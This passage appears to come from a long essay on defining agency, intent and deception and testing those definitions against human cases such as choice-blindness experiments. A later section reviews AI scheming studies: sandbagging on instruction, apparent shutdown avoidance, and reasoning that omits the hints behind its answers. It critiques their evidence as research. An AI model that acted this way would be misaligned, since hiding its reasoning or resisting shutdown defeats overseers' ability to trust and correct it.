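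| Prediction compared with mechanical rules | A shopper changes direction at every aisle | False exclusion | A goal that stays fixed |
| Prediction compared with chance | A prisoner tries an electronic lock that never fails | False exclusion | Full information |
| Adapting when consequences change | A couple decide not to have children, and the test includes evolution | Wrong goal | A clear boundary around the system |
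| Adapting when consequences change | A woman in a hurry gives a practised response that no longer works | False exclusion, if that response decides the matter | Judging a moment instead of a learning history |
| A utility function over money | Most people make the Allais choices | False exclusion | Near-optimal choice |
| A single utility function | A smoker wishes he could stop | Wrong goal | One unified decision-maker |
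| Intent, defined causally | A driver carries on to the shop after the lamp has sold out | False exclusion | Near-optimal choice |
| Intent, scored on five dimensions | A man throws a glass | False exclusion | A goal that stays fixed |
| Deception, traditional definition | A mother deceives herself about her son | Contradiction | One unified decision-maker |
| Deception that requires knowing the truth | A salesman comes to believe his own pitch | False exclusion, arguably | Judging a moment instead of a learning history |
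| Deception inferred from long and short questions | A woman loses track of 20 connecting buses | False inclusion | Near-optimal choice |

### Which definitions share which assumptions

Describing a person with a single utility function assumes that the person is one unified decision-maker. The traditional definition of deception relies on the same assumption. Shard theory avoids it, as does representing incomplete preferences with a committee of utility functions.

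Other definitions need *a goal that stays fixed*. Optimization power requires one ranking for the whole episode, Flint's definition requires one target, and the Functional Intentionality Test gives a low score to a goal that lasts only a few seconds. The comparison with mechanical rules allows occasional changes of goal. The causal definitions of intent mostly avoid the problem because they refer to what someone wanted when they chose.

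Only the search definition needs *a goal stored in readable form*. With behavioural definitions, an observer instead has to choose among the many goals that fit the same behaviour.

*Near-optimal choice* is the most common assumption. Kenton and colleagues' proof relies on it, as do expected utility theory and the causal definitions of intent. The two predictive measures allow for mistakes, but only ones that look random, so they can be wrong about a dieter who gives in whenever she sees a menu.

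Optimization power and the comparison with chance assume *full information*, because they measure people by the actual effects of their actions. The adaptation test also works only on people who know what has changed. The causal definitions of intent avoid this by using the agent's own beliefs, but that makes it tempting to assume that minds are readable.

It is also hard to give up both *a clear boundary* and *judging a moment*. A definition that covers only the present leaves out the learning behind a practised response. Krstić's account of deception avoids this by including the history that gave a behaviour its function, and the wider version of the adaptation test includes the process that created the system. But someone then has to decide where that process begins. A commuter's habits come from her own learning, while her taste for sugar comes largely from evolution. Flint avoids drawing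 a boundary by treating a whole building site as one system, and so never identifies the builders as agents.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

Choices like these may be unavoidable. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making four choices, which together form a *reference frame*. They start from an account of agency that owes most to a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. On this account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Each condition requires a choice:

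- *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Similarly, one can treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers. Which policy is best for the agent can change with the choice.
- *Source of action.* A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, while a bird is the source of its own wingbeats. To identify sources in less obvious cases, an observer needs a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables the model contains.
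- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C fits the goal of setting it to 20 °C. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all. The observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs. It adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

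Since an agent must meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself depends on the frame. They present this as a philosophical argument, without a formal proof or a rule for choosing a frame. They also call the choices "arbitrary", but their argument shows only that an observer has to choose, not that every choice is equally good.

A woman is walking to a friend's new flat, following directions on her phone. If the system's boundary includes the phone, the system compares routes and picks the quickest, so it meets the search definition more clearly than most people do. If the boundary excludes the phone, she only turns where the screen shows an arrow. A model that contains the route and her turns makes the phone look like the source of the action, but adding the address she typed in makes her the source. Her turns fit both the goal of reaching the flat and the goal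 of obeying the arrows. When a closed street changes the route, we can describe her as adapting or as applying the same rule to a new arrow.

We can answer some of these questions by looking beyond the walk. If the battery dies, she will probably ask someone the way, so obeying the arrows was not her goal. If she leaves the phone on a bench, it won't get to the flat on its own. Observers who draw the boundary in different places can agree on both predictions.

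### A person within a firm

A firm can have a goal that none of its members has. Suppose a saleswoman wants only good ratings from her manager, and the manager wants only to predict correctly how much profit each sale will bring. Neither is trying to raise profits. But to get good ratings, she sells whatever the manager expects to be profitable, so the firm behaves as if it wanted profit.

Some AI systems have the same structure. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor chooses the actions that a critic rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also describe the two as a single agent that pursues the reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that this description is a valid simplification of the two-agent model. An evaluator who examined the goals of the actor and the critic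 only separately could miss the goal of the whole system.

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as an agent when treating it as one correctly predicts what it does, including after someone changes its members' preferences. They tried this on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much to pollute. They changed what the citizens wanted, then predicted each country's pollution as if the country were one agent with its own utility function. The comparison was a baseline that always predicted the original level:

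| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| A scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others | 95.0% lower |
| The median of what citizens want | 88.6% lower |
| The choice of one citizen picked at random | 9.3% higher |

The simulation is deliberately simple, and other utility functions might fit better or worse. But it shows that choosing a frame does not determine the verdict, because the same frame worked for two ways of voting and failed for the third. So in the saleswoman's case, "she is an agent" and "the firm is an agent" can both be true. This also complicates alignment. *a phylogeny of agents* points out that one firm made up of AIs can look aligned or misaligned depending on the kind of agency an observer ascribes to it.

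### Is agency then only a matter of perspective?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

The objection overlooks that a quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track, and anyone who chooses the same frame gets the same answer. But physicists can also convert one speed into the other, and Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion for agency. Without one, two observers with different frames may have no way to reconcile their verdicts. The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that the choice of frame is arbitrary,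 but little reason to doubt that a choice is necessary.

Kagan and colleagues' own proposal also seems to need a frame. It sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, and Class III systems change their rule as a result of their own activity. They consider Class III necessary but not sufficient for agency. Simple human reflexes are in Class I. Blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing, is tentatively placed in Class II. A person as a whole is in Class III, and so is an electronic component that slowly adjusts its sensitivity to recent activity.

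However, the component's adjustments follow fixed equations. If we count its sensitivity as part of its memory instead of its rule, it belongs in Class II. Abel and colleagues describe this choice under adaptation. Thermostats pose a similar problem because Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

### Loosening a clause until it admits people

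The most obvious way to repair a false exclusion is to weaken the clause that causes it, but the weaker clause tends to admit thermostats too, as with the search definition.

If we loosen the definition enough to clearly include the man strolling to the shop, it also includes a thermostat. People often compare only two or three options, so we could require only two, and a thermostat has two, heating and not heating. Nobody has found an explicit objective in a human brain, so we could accept any internal state that determines which option wins. The thermostat's setting does this, and anyone can read it off the dial. The stroller may not compare options at all, so we could require only that a system keep reaching some result despite disturbances, which a thermostat does by keeping a room warm when the weather changes.

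The adaptation test has the same problem, because the wider version that counts a commuter as an agent when she acts out of habit also counts a thermostat and its designers, taken together, as an agent.

One could add a clause that includes the commuter and excludes the thermostat, for example by counting a learning process only if it takes place inside the system. But this clause also excludes the chest-and-keys agent once its training has ended, and safety researchers want to know about systems like that. A clause added to get the right answer about people and thermostats may well give the wrong answer about a new kind of system.

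### Degrees, episodes and profiles

Another option is to include the thermostat but give it a low score. Dennett, Flint, and MacDermott and colleagues all treat agency or optimization as a matter of degree. On this approach, no one needs a sharp line until they have to act on the result, for example by deciding whether a system needs extra oversight. They then need a threshold, which the definition does not supply. A low score can also be ambiguous, as it was for the prisoner who could not leave.

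In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the idea that agency comes in degrees. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social situations, not a quantity inside an individual. They cite a study in which only some people came to see a chatbot as an agent. They also warn that companies could use talk of "increasingly agentic" AI to shift blame from themselves to their products.

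The warning is fair, and it gives developers a reason to report what they measured instead of announcing that a system "has agency". But the argument doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, because whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions stop working doesn't depend on whether anyone regards it as an agent.

Applying a definition to episodes, or to parts of a person, works well for inconsistent people such as the dieter. But a verdict about one episode is only weak evidence about the next. Bob plans his escape for only an hour a day, so a guard who observed him at lunch would learn nothing about the plan. Dividing people into parts makes it unclear whether the person as a whole wants anything.

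A more informative repair is to use several dimensions. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed six in 2020, each of them a matter of degree:

| Property | What a system with a lot of it does |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones |
| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes |
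| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future |
| Coherence | Is united behind the plan it judges best |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change |

This describes the awkward human cases without excluding anyone. The man who returns a book because he promised to is less consequentialist than someone who weighs the benefits, the torn dieter lacks coherence, and the commuter who turns towards her old office is briefly inflexible. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of the six traits, while a satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around traffic.

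Kenton and colleagues object that each property leaves room for interpretation, and that Ngo has in mind a much stronger kind of agency than they do. A list also gives no overall verdict, so an evaluator can't use the six properties to decide whether a system that makes long plans with trivial aims is more dangerous than one that has vast aims but plans badly.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile across seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They are willing to call a sponge larva an agent, though one that ranks low on these dimensions, because it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust. A grain of sand that drifts along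 a similar path is not an agent. Counting the vacuum cleaner as an agent does little harm when its profile is given, as long as nobody shortens the profile to the word "agent" and then draws conclusions that apply only to people.

### Dropping the concept, or accepting the verdict

Researchers could also stop asking whether a system is an agent and ask about particular dangers, such as whether it will resist shutdown or hide its mistakes. Each question has a fairly clear test, and nobody needs to decide whether people are agents. But a list of dangers covers only what someone thought to include. A prison architect could check for tunnels, stolen keys and bribed guards, but knowing that a prisoner wants to escape is more useful because it warns the architect about methods that aren't on the list. The concept of a goal helps with that kind of prediction, so a developer who stops using it needs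 another way to anticipate unlisted dangers.

The remaining option is to accept that people lack the property, just as Barnett was inclined to say that people are not optimizers. This is easy to accept if the property is a technical one that people only approximate. Few people object to the claim that humans do not maximise expected utility, for example. It is harder to accept, as Barnett saw, if researchers want to use the property to identify dangerous systems, because they would then have to show separately that it adds to the danger.

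### Whether agency is a natural kind

All these repairs except dropping the concept assume that agency is worth defining. In *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026), Beard questions whether agency has a correct definition. Beard uses *natural kind* to mean a category that reflects how the world is instead of serving our particular interests. Such a category has either a clear boundary or a clear property that things have to some extent. Beard thinks agency has neither and is instead a useful construct, like money or weeds, that summarises many facts about how a system makes and carries out decisions.

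Beard compares this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. For Parfit, questions about whether someone is still the same person are really about other facts, and talk of identity is a convenient summary that can fail in unusual cases. Similarly, the word "agent" may work well when people talk about people but mislead them about AI. Beard worries in particular that researchers treat an ideal utility maximiser as the true agent and people as poor copies of it, then expect advanced AI to approach the ideal. If such descriptions enter an AI's training data, they might even help make the AI fit them.

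One commenter replied that Beard's standard may be too strict. On a more relaxed view, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a kind is natural if it is useful in science, and agency then qualifies just as well as many concepts in biology. The commenter also pointed out that many accounts of agency do not involve maximising utility, so criticisms of that ideal do not apply to them. Beard largely agreed, but thought that people often tacitly assume that agents will try to become rational. Another commenter argued that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that can move, sense and manipulate things, but accepted that no neat utility function describes such organisms. Beard replied that evolution often produces solutions that are merely good enough.

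*Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* raises a different challenge. Crab-like animals have evolved several times from different ancestors, so common descent cannot explain why they look alike. Similarly, if agency depends on how an observer models the world, something has to explain why observers so often agree that humans are agents and rocks are not. The post suggests that the world contains some structure that people find useful to recognise, whatever their goals. A commenter on the post goes further and argues that agency is objective but will turn out to be several things. People once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, but this did not make heat subjective.

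*We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which takes many forms and uses many mechanisms but has some principles in common, such as evolution. One reader thought the flaws in expected utility theory pointed to a much better theory yet to be discovered. The post's author replied that there may be no elegant theory of agents with limited abilities, only different models for different aspects of them.

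The errors in the table fit this last view fairly well. If they all came from a single mistake, one repair should fix most of them. But letting an agent change its goal doesn't correct the verdict on the prisoner with false beliefs, and using the prisoner's beliefs doesn't correct the verdict on the driver who acts against his own judgement. That doesn't rule out a deeper theory, since biologists also had long lists of exceptions before Darwin. It also doesn't mean that agency is unreal. A definition of life that required every organism to reproduce would exclude mules, and the sensible response would be to ask why the definition required reproduction.

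## How far the human check can be trusted

Biologists can reject a definition of life that excludes mules because nobody doubts that mules are alive. We can reject a definition of intent for excluding people only if we are similarly confident that people have intentions. We have good grounds for that confidence, but it has limits.

### Why people are good evidence

Humans are the best-studied general intelligence. Psychologists have experimented on them for well over a century, neuroscientists can scan their brains, and anyone can ask them what they are trying to do. Researchers can record far more of what happens inside an AI system, but they disagree about whether it has goals, while hardly anyone doubts that people do.

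In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that alignment researchers neglect the evidence from humans. Their example was the problem of building an AI that cares about diamonds. Researchers had approached it by asking how to make an idealised mathematical agent's utility function refer to diamonds, and Turner and Pope saw little reason to expect that approach to produce an answer. But some people do care about diamonds, so there must be a true account of how a mind comes to care about them, even if nobody has worked it out yet.

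One reader of their essay stated the human check directly, saying that frameworks for thinking about intelligent agents often prompted the question "are humans expressible in your framework?" and that the answer often seemed to be no. Another reader replied that people get along partly because they have similar amounts of power, and pointed to how people treat animals. A defender answered that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight also apply to aircraft that can.

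Turner and Pope's argument is about how people acquire values. The human check relies only on people having values, goals and intentions, so it can work even if we know little about where these come from. It is more vulnerable to mistakes about which goals people have. A third reader doubted that anybody values diamonds as such, and suggested that people want a scarce status symbol that advertisers taught them to admire.

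### Mistakes about people

People may not know why they do what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known example, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices with general theories about why people choose things, much as an onlooker would.

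In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned later. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as saying they had picked a solemn-looking woman because she was smiling. Raters who did not know which faces the experimenter had swapped found the explanations for swapped faces as confident and detailed as those for faces people had really chosen.

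Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*, and it is not limited to faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that people noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the face experiment on computers in Singapore, where people reported 16.9% of swaps at the time. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported only about 10% of swaps at the time but more than half afterwards.

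That gap suggests some people notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing 64 people eight swaps each on a computer. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pictures.

| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
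| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that they picked out later | 83% | 29% |
| Swaps that they neither reported nor picked out | 7% | 26% |

Ten people in the first experiment never objected to a swap, and nine of them said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at ones they had chosen, even on trials where they said nothing, which suggests surprise. But picking out a swap later does not prove that someone noticed it at the time, because a person who remembers which picture she chose can work out what happened once she hears about the trick. With faces, people also failed to pick out most of the swaps they had not reported. Choice blindness is therefore probably real, but less common than the early figures imply.

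These results affect how we should interpret a definition's failure on the human check. Suppose a definition counted a choice as intentional only if the chooser would object to getting the opposite result. On the 2005 figures, it would exclude roughly three quarters of the choices that the experimenter tampered with. The later experiments suggest that much of this would happen because some people were just going along with the experimenter, rather than because the definition is faulty or people's intentions are vaguer than we thought.

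There is also evidence that people know fairly well what drives their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two homes, each described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. People then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films, it averaged 0.57. Other people who saw all of someone's choices, and could earn money by working out the weights, were less accurate, so the choosers were probably not just inferring their own weights from their choices. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

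People were less reliable about *how* they had combined the features. In the two studies of homes, only about 35% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, such as looking at one feature and ignoring the rest, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personality or ability measures that Morris and colleagues tried predicted whose reports were accurate.

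Critics have also disputed how much Nisbett and Wilson showed. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review was selective and that their data do not hold up once you account for participants responding to what the experimenter seems to expect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to tell us. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do (quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*).

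This exception covers much of what the human check needs. A man who is trying to get out of debt can reliably report that plan, but asking him will not settle whether he formed it by comparing options against an explicit objective, because that is a fact about a mental process. The check is therefore more trustworthy for definitions of intent and deception than for definitions that require a particular internal process.

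Invented episodes avoid some of these doubts. If we stipulate that Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, no experiment could reveal that he had some other motive. But his case tests only what we mean by "intend", not what goes on in the minds of real arsonists.

### One evolved species

A definition might fit every human being and still miss a dangerous system that is unlike humans. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that modern AI systems can solve expert-level problems but fail in unintuitive ways, and that human social norms and institutions do not constrain them. Suppose a definition required an agent to have one continuous memory. It would pass most human checks, because nearly everyone has one. But it would overlook a thousand copies of a language model that each work for an hour, save the plan in a shared file for the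 next copy, and then forget everything.

This is a good reason not to treat passing the human check as proof that a definition is correct, but failing the check still counts against it. If a definition of agency excludes people by mistake, it will probably also exclude some AI systems for the same reason, even if those systems are strange in other ways. Such a system could still do harm, even if it behaved as inconsistently as a dieter.

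People are also more varied than the usual examples suggest. A man who can no longer form new memories may run his life from a notebook, and his case would reveal the problem with the definition above without anyone having to think about AI. Timaite and Castelle cite a similar warning from Symons and Abumusab that accounts of agency based on adult cognition risk excluding children. But no human can copy themselves or hold a thousand conversations at once, so researchers need other test cases for systems that can.

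### Words that people made for each other

People learned to use words such as "intend" and "deceive" by applying them to one another, so it is almost guaranteed that people intend things. A sceptic could therefore object that the human check only measures how closely a definition describes humans.

The complaint would be fair if the definitions meant no more than the everyday words. But a definition may require that people search through options for one that scores well on an explicit objective, and psychologists had to run experiments to make progress on whether they do. A definition can therefore fail when tested on people, even though everyone already agreed that people have goals. A greater danger is that researchers will apply a word to a machine and assume that everything it suggests about people is also true of the machine.

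Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think this has happened in research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

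Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The study presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could not rule out that they were simply following instructions. In other studies, a model receives conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and researchers describe its wavering as an attempt to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model might waver in the same way over something harmless, such as being told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better.

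They want better evidence about whether AI systems scheme because they take the risk seriously, and they do not argue that AI systems cannot scheme. Their criticism concerns what particular studies from 2025 and earlier could show, so it provides little evidence about how later models behave.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf worry about the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias. An evaluator may conclude that a model lacks an ability when something incidental, such as a confusing prompt, kept the model from showing it. Or the evaluator may dismiss a real ability because the model uses a different method from people. Evaluators can also easily hold a model to a standard that people would fail.

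One of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues discuss shows how this could happen. Researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning mentioned relying on them only 20–30% of the time. Some people have interpreted this as deception. Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody knows how often to expect such omissions from a model that isn't deceiving anyone. The stocking shoppers are roughly comparable, since none of them mentioned that position affected their choices, and nobody accuses them of deception.

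Summerfield and colleagues may themselves set too high a standard when they question whether a model can "pretend". They argue that pretending means keeping one's own identity separate from an assumed one, and that a model that can play any role has no identity of its own. But a con man who has lived under a dozen names and hardly knows who he is any more is still pretending when he tells a widow that he manages a bank, because he knows that he does not. The useful question about a model is whether it keeps track of what is true while it says something else, and researchers can investigate that without deciding whether it has a self.

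### When a definition may depart from ordinary use

Sometimes a definition should disagree with common sense. In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, but it should also be precise, fairly simple and, above all, fruitful, which for Carnap meant that scientists could use it to state general laws. For example, people once called whales fish, but zoologists found a narrower concept of fish that excluded whales more useful. The everyday use of the word gave them no reason to abandon that concept.

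Someone who defines an optimizer by internal search can defend excluding a man strolling to the shop in the same way that zoologists defend excluding whales from the fish. But the zoologists' classification helps us make predictions. If we know that an animal is a mammal, we can predict that it breathes air and suckles its young. Calling the definition of an optimizer technical only protects it from criticism unless researchers can show a comparable benefit from excluding people, such as evidence that systems with explicit objectives fail in some distinctive way.

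Johansson and colleagues see choice blindness as a further reason not to tie the technical concept of intention too closely to common sense. If common sense is partly wrong about how people make choices, a definition that matched it perfectly would reproduce the error. Later experiments, however, found that common sense had been less wrong than it first seemed, so a definition that departed from ordinary use because of the 2005 figures would now look hasty.

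### Starting from intuitions or from the danger

In 2021, a review by Adam Shimi and colleagues led to a dispute about how much ordinary judgements should count. The review collected what people had written about goal-directedness and drew out five tests for any proposed definition:

- *Restricted goals.* The definition does not allow every possible utility function to count as a goal.
- *Explainability.* The more goal-directed a system is, the more its goals help to predict its behaviour, compared with a mechanical description.
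- *Generalization.* More goal-directed systems adapt better when their surroundings change.
- *Far-sightedness.* More goal-directed systems consider consequences further in the future.
- *Efficiency.* More goal-directed systems move towards their goals more efficiently, though they need not be able to achieve difficult ones. A poor chess player may want to win as much as a good one.

The reviewers did not endorse all five. They followed a suggestion by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, that intuitions play the same role in philosophy as experimental data in science. A definition should mostly agree with our intuitions in simple and obvious cases, and anyone who overrides an intuition needs strong support from elsewhere.

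Far-sightedness would be hard to derive from people. The man who threw his glass across the bar clearly had a goal, even though it lasted only about a second. The review acknowledges that psychologists and Dennett don't treat long-term consequences as especially important. It suggests that alignment researchers emphasise them because of particular dangers, including deceptive alignment, which requires a system to plan ahead.

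One reader thought the reviewers should have started with the arguments that goal-directed AI would be dangerous, then looked for a definition that made those arguments work. If none existed, this reader reasoned, the arguments were wrong, which would be good news. Rohin Shah also preferred whichever definition made the risk argument work best, and doubted that explainability mattered to that argument.

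Shimi called this the *backward approach* and wrote a separate post against it. Shimi thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no property could make the arguments work, and that it was better to start by defining precisely the cluster of ideas people already associate with goals, then check whether the arguments held for it. If they didn't, Shimi would take this as strong evidence that they failed in general, but admitted that this was a bet.

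Richard Ngo replied by asking which intuitions the forward approach would use. Intuitions about human goals alone would probably leave out important ideas, while intuitions about superintelligent machines would reintroduce the danger, so the two approaches would end up similar. Ngo also expected no more from a formal definition of agency than from a formal definition of tables or democracy. Ngo preferred to identify traits that dangerous AI systems would share with dangerous people, such as making long-term plans. Researchers could then look for traits that add a lot of danger but little capability, and try to train systems that lack them.

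Shimi conceded that the distinction between the two approaches had "felt shakier by the day", but still thought there was a basic concept of goal-directedness, close to the human kind, that researchers could adapt for alignment. Joseph Halpern's work was a model for this. His method, as the philosopher Jonathan Livengood had described it, is very close to explication. Halpern starts from the puzzles philosophers discuss, formalises a central idea, then adjusts it to the problem at hand, even if the result looks odd compared with ordinary language.

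Ngo's objection seems right about the limits of the human check. Human cases can show that a trait is not necessary for having a goal, as the man with the glass does for far-sightedness, but they cannot show whether safety researchers should care about the trait. Answering that requires an argument about harm. The man can injure someone tonight, but he will not spend a year preparing to do it, so a bouncer is enough protection against him. A definition for safety work could reasonably ignore him, as long as its name made clear that it covered only long-term goals.

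### How much one failure should count

An illustrative calculation shows how much mistakes about people weaken the check. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a definition is sound, meaning that it is good enough for its purpose. We then apply it to people who seem to have the property. A sound definition excludes them 10% of the time, perhaps for a good technical reason, and an unsound one excludes them 40% of the time. If the definition excludes someone, Bayes' rule gives our new confidence that it is sound:

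(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20.

Now suppose that half of our verdicts about people are no better than coin flips. A sound definition will then appear to fail 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5), and an unsound one 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5). After a failure, our confidence falls only to

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.40.

The same arithmetic covers other results:

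| Result | Confidence if verdicts are reliable | Confidence if half are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 60% | 56% |
| One failure | 20% | 40% |
| Two failures | 6% | 31% |
| Four failures | 0.4% | 16% |

With these numbers, four unreliable failures count against a definition slightly more than one reliable failure does. A single pass adds little support for a definition in either column. The rows with several failures also assume that the episodes are independent. Four stories about absent-minded commuters might all be misleading in the same way, in which case they should count for little more than one.

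### Making the verdicts more reliable

A tester can make the check more reliable by carefully choosing specific episodes. Suppose that on her first morning on a ward, a nurse reads a label, works out a dose and measures it into a syringe. The tester can say exactly what the nurse was trying to do and what she would have done if the label had been different.

The tester should then pair this deliberate act with a habitual one that is otherwise as similar as possible. A year later, the same nurse measures the same dose while chatting to a colleague. If the definition includes the first act but excludes the second, one of its conditions probably depends on deliberation, and the tester can ask whether it should. It would help to know whether she would still notice a changed label, because that would show whether her routine served a goal or was mere repetition. With only the second act, the tester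 could not tell whether the definition excluded it for being habitual or would exclude anything the nurse did.

The same job also provides controls that are not agents. A plastic stop on the syringe may halt the plunger at exactly the right dose, and a definition that counts the stop as pursuing the patient's health is too broad. An electronic pump that corrects its own flow is less obvious, and a tester who has no opinion about it should record that instead of forcing a yes or a no.

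Testers need to write down all these verdicts before anyone works out what the definition implies. Otherwise, their opinion of the definition can sway their judgment of whether the chatting nurse was really pursuing anything. It also helps to record the basis for each verdict, since what the nurse did is usually better evidence than her later explanation. Ideally, the verdicts would come from several people who have never seen the definition, just as Johansson and colleagues used raters who did not know which faces the experimenter had swapped. If those people disagree about the chatting nurse, her case should count for little, however the definition classifies her.
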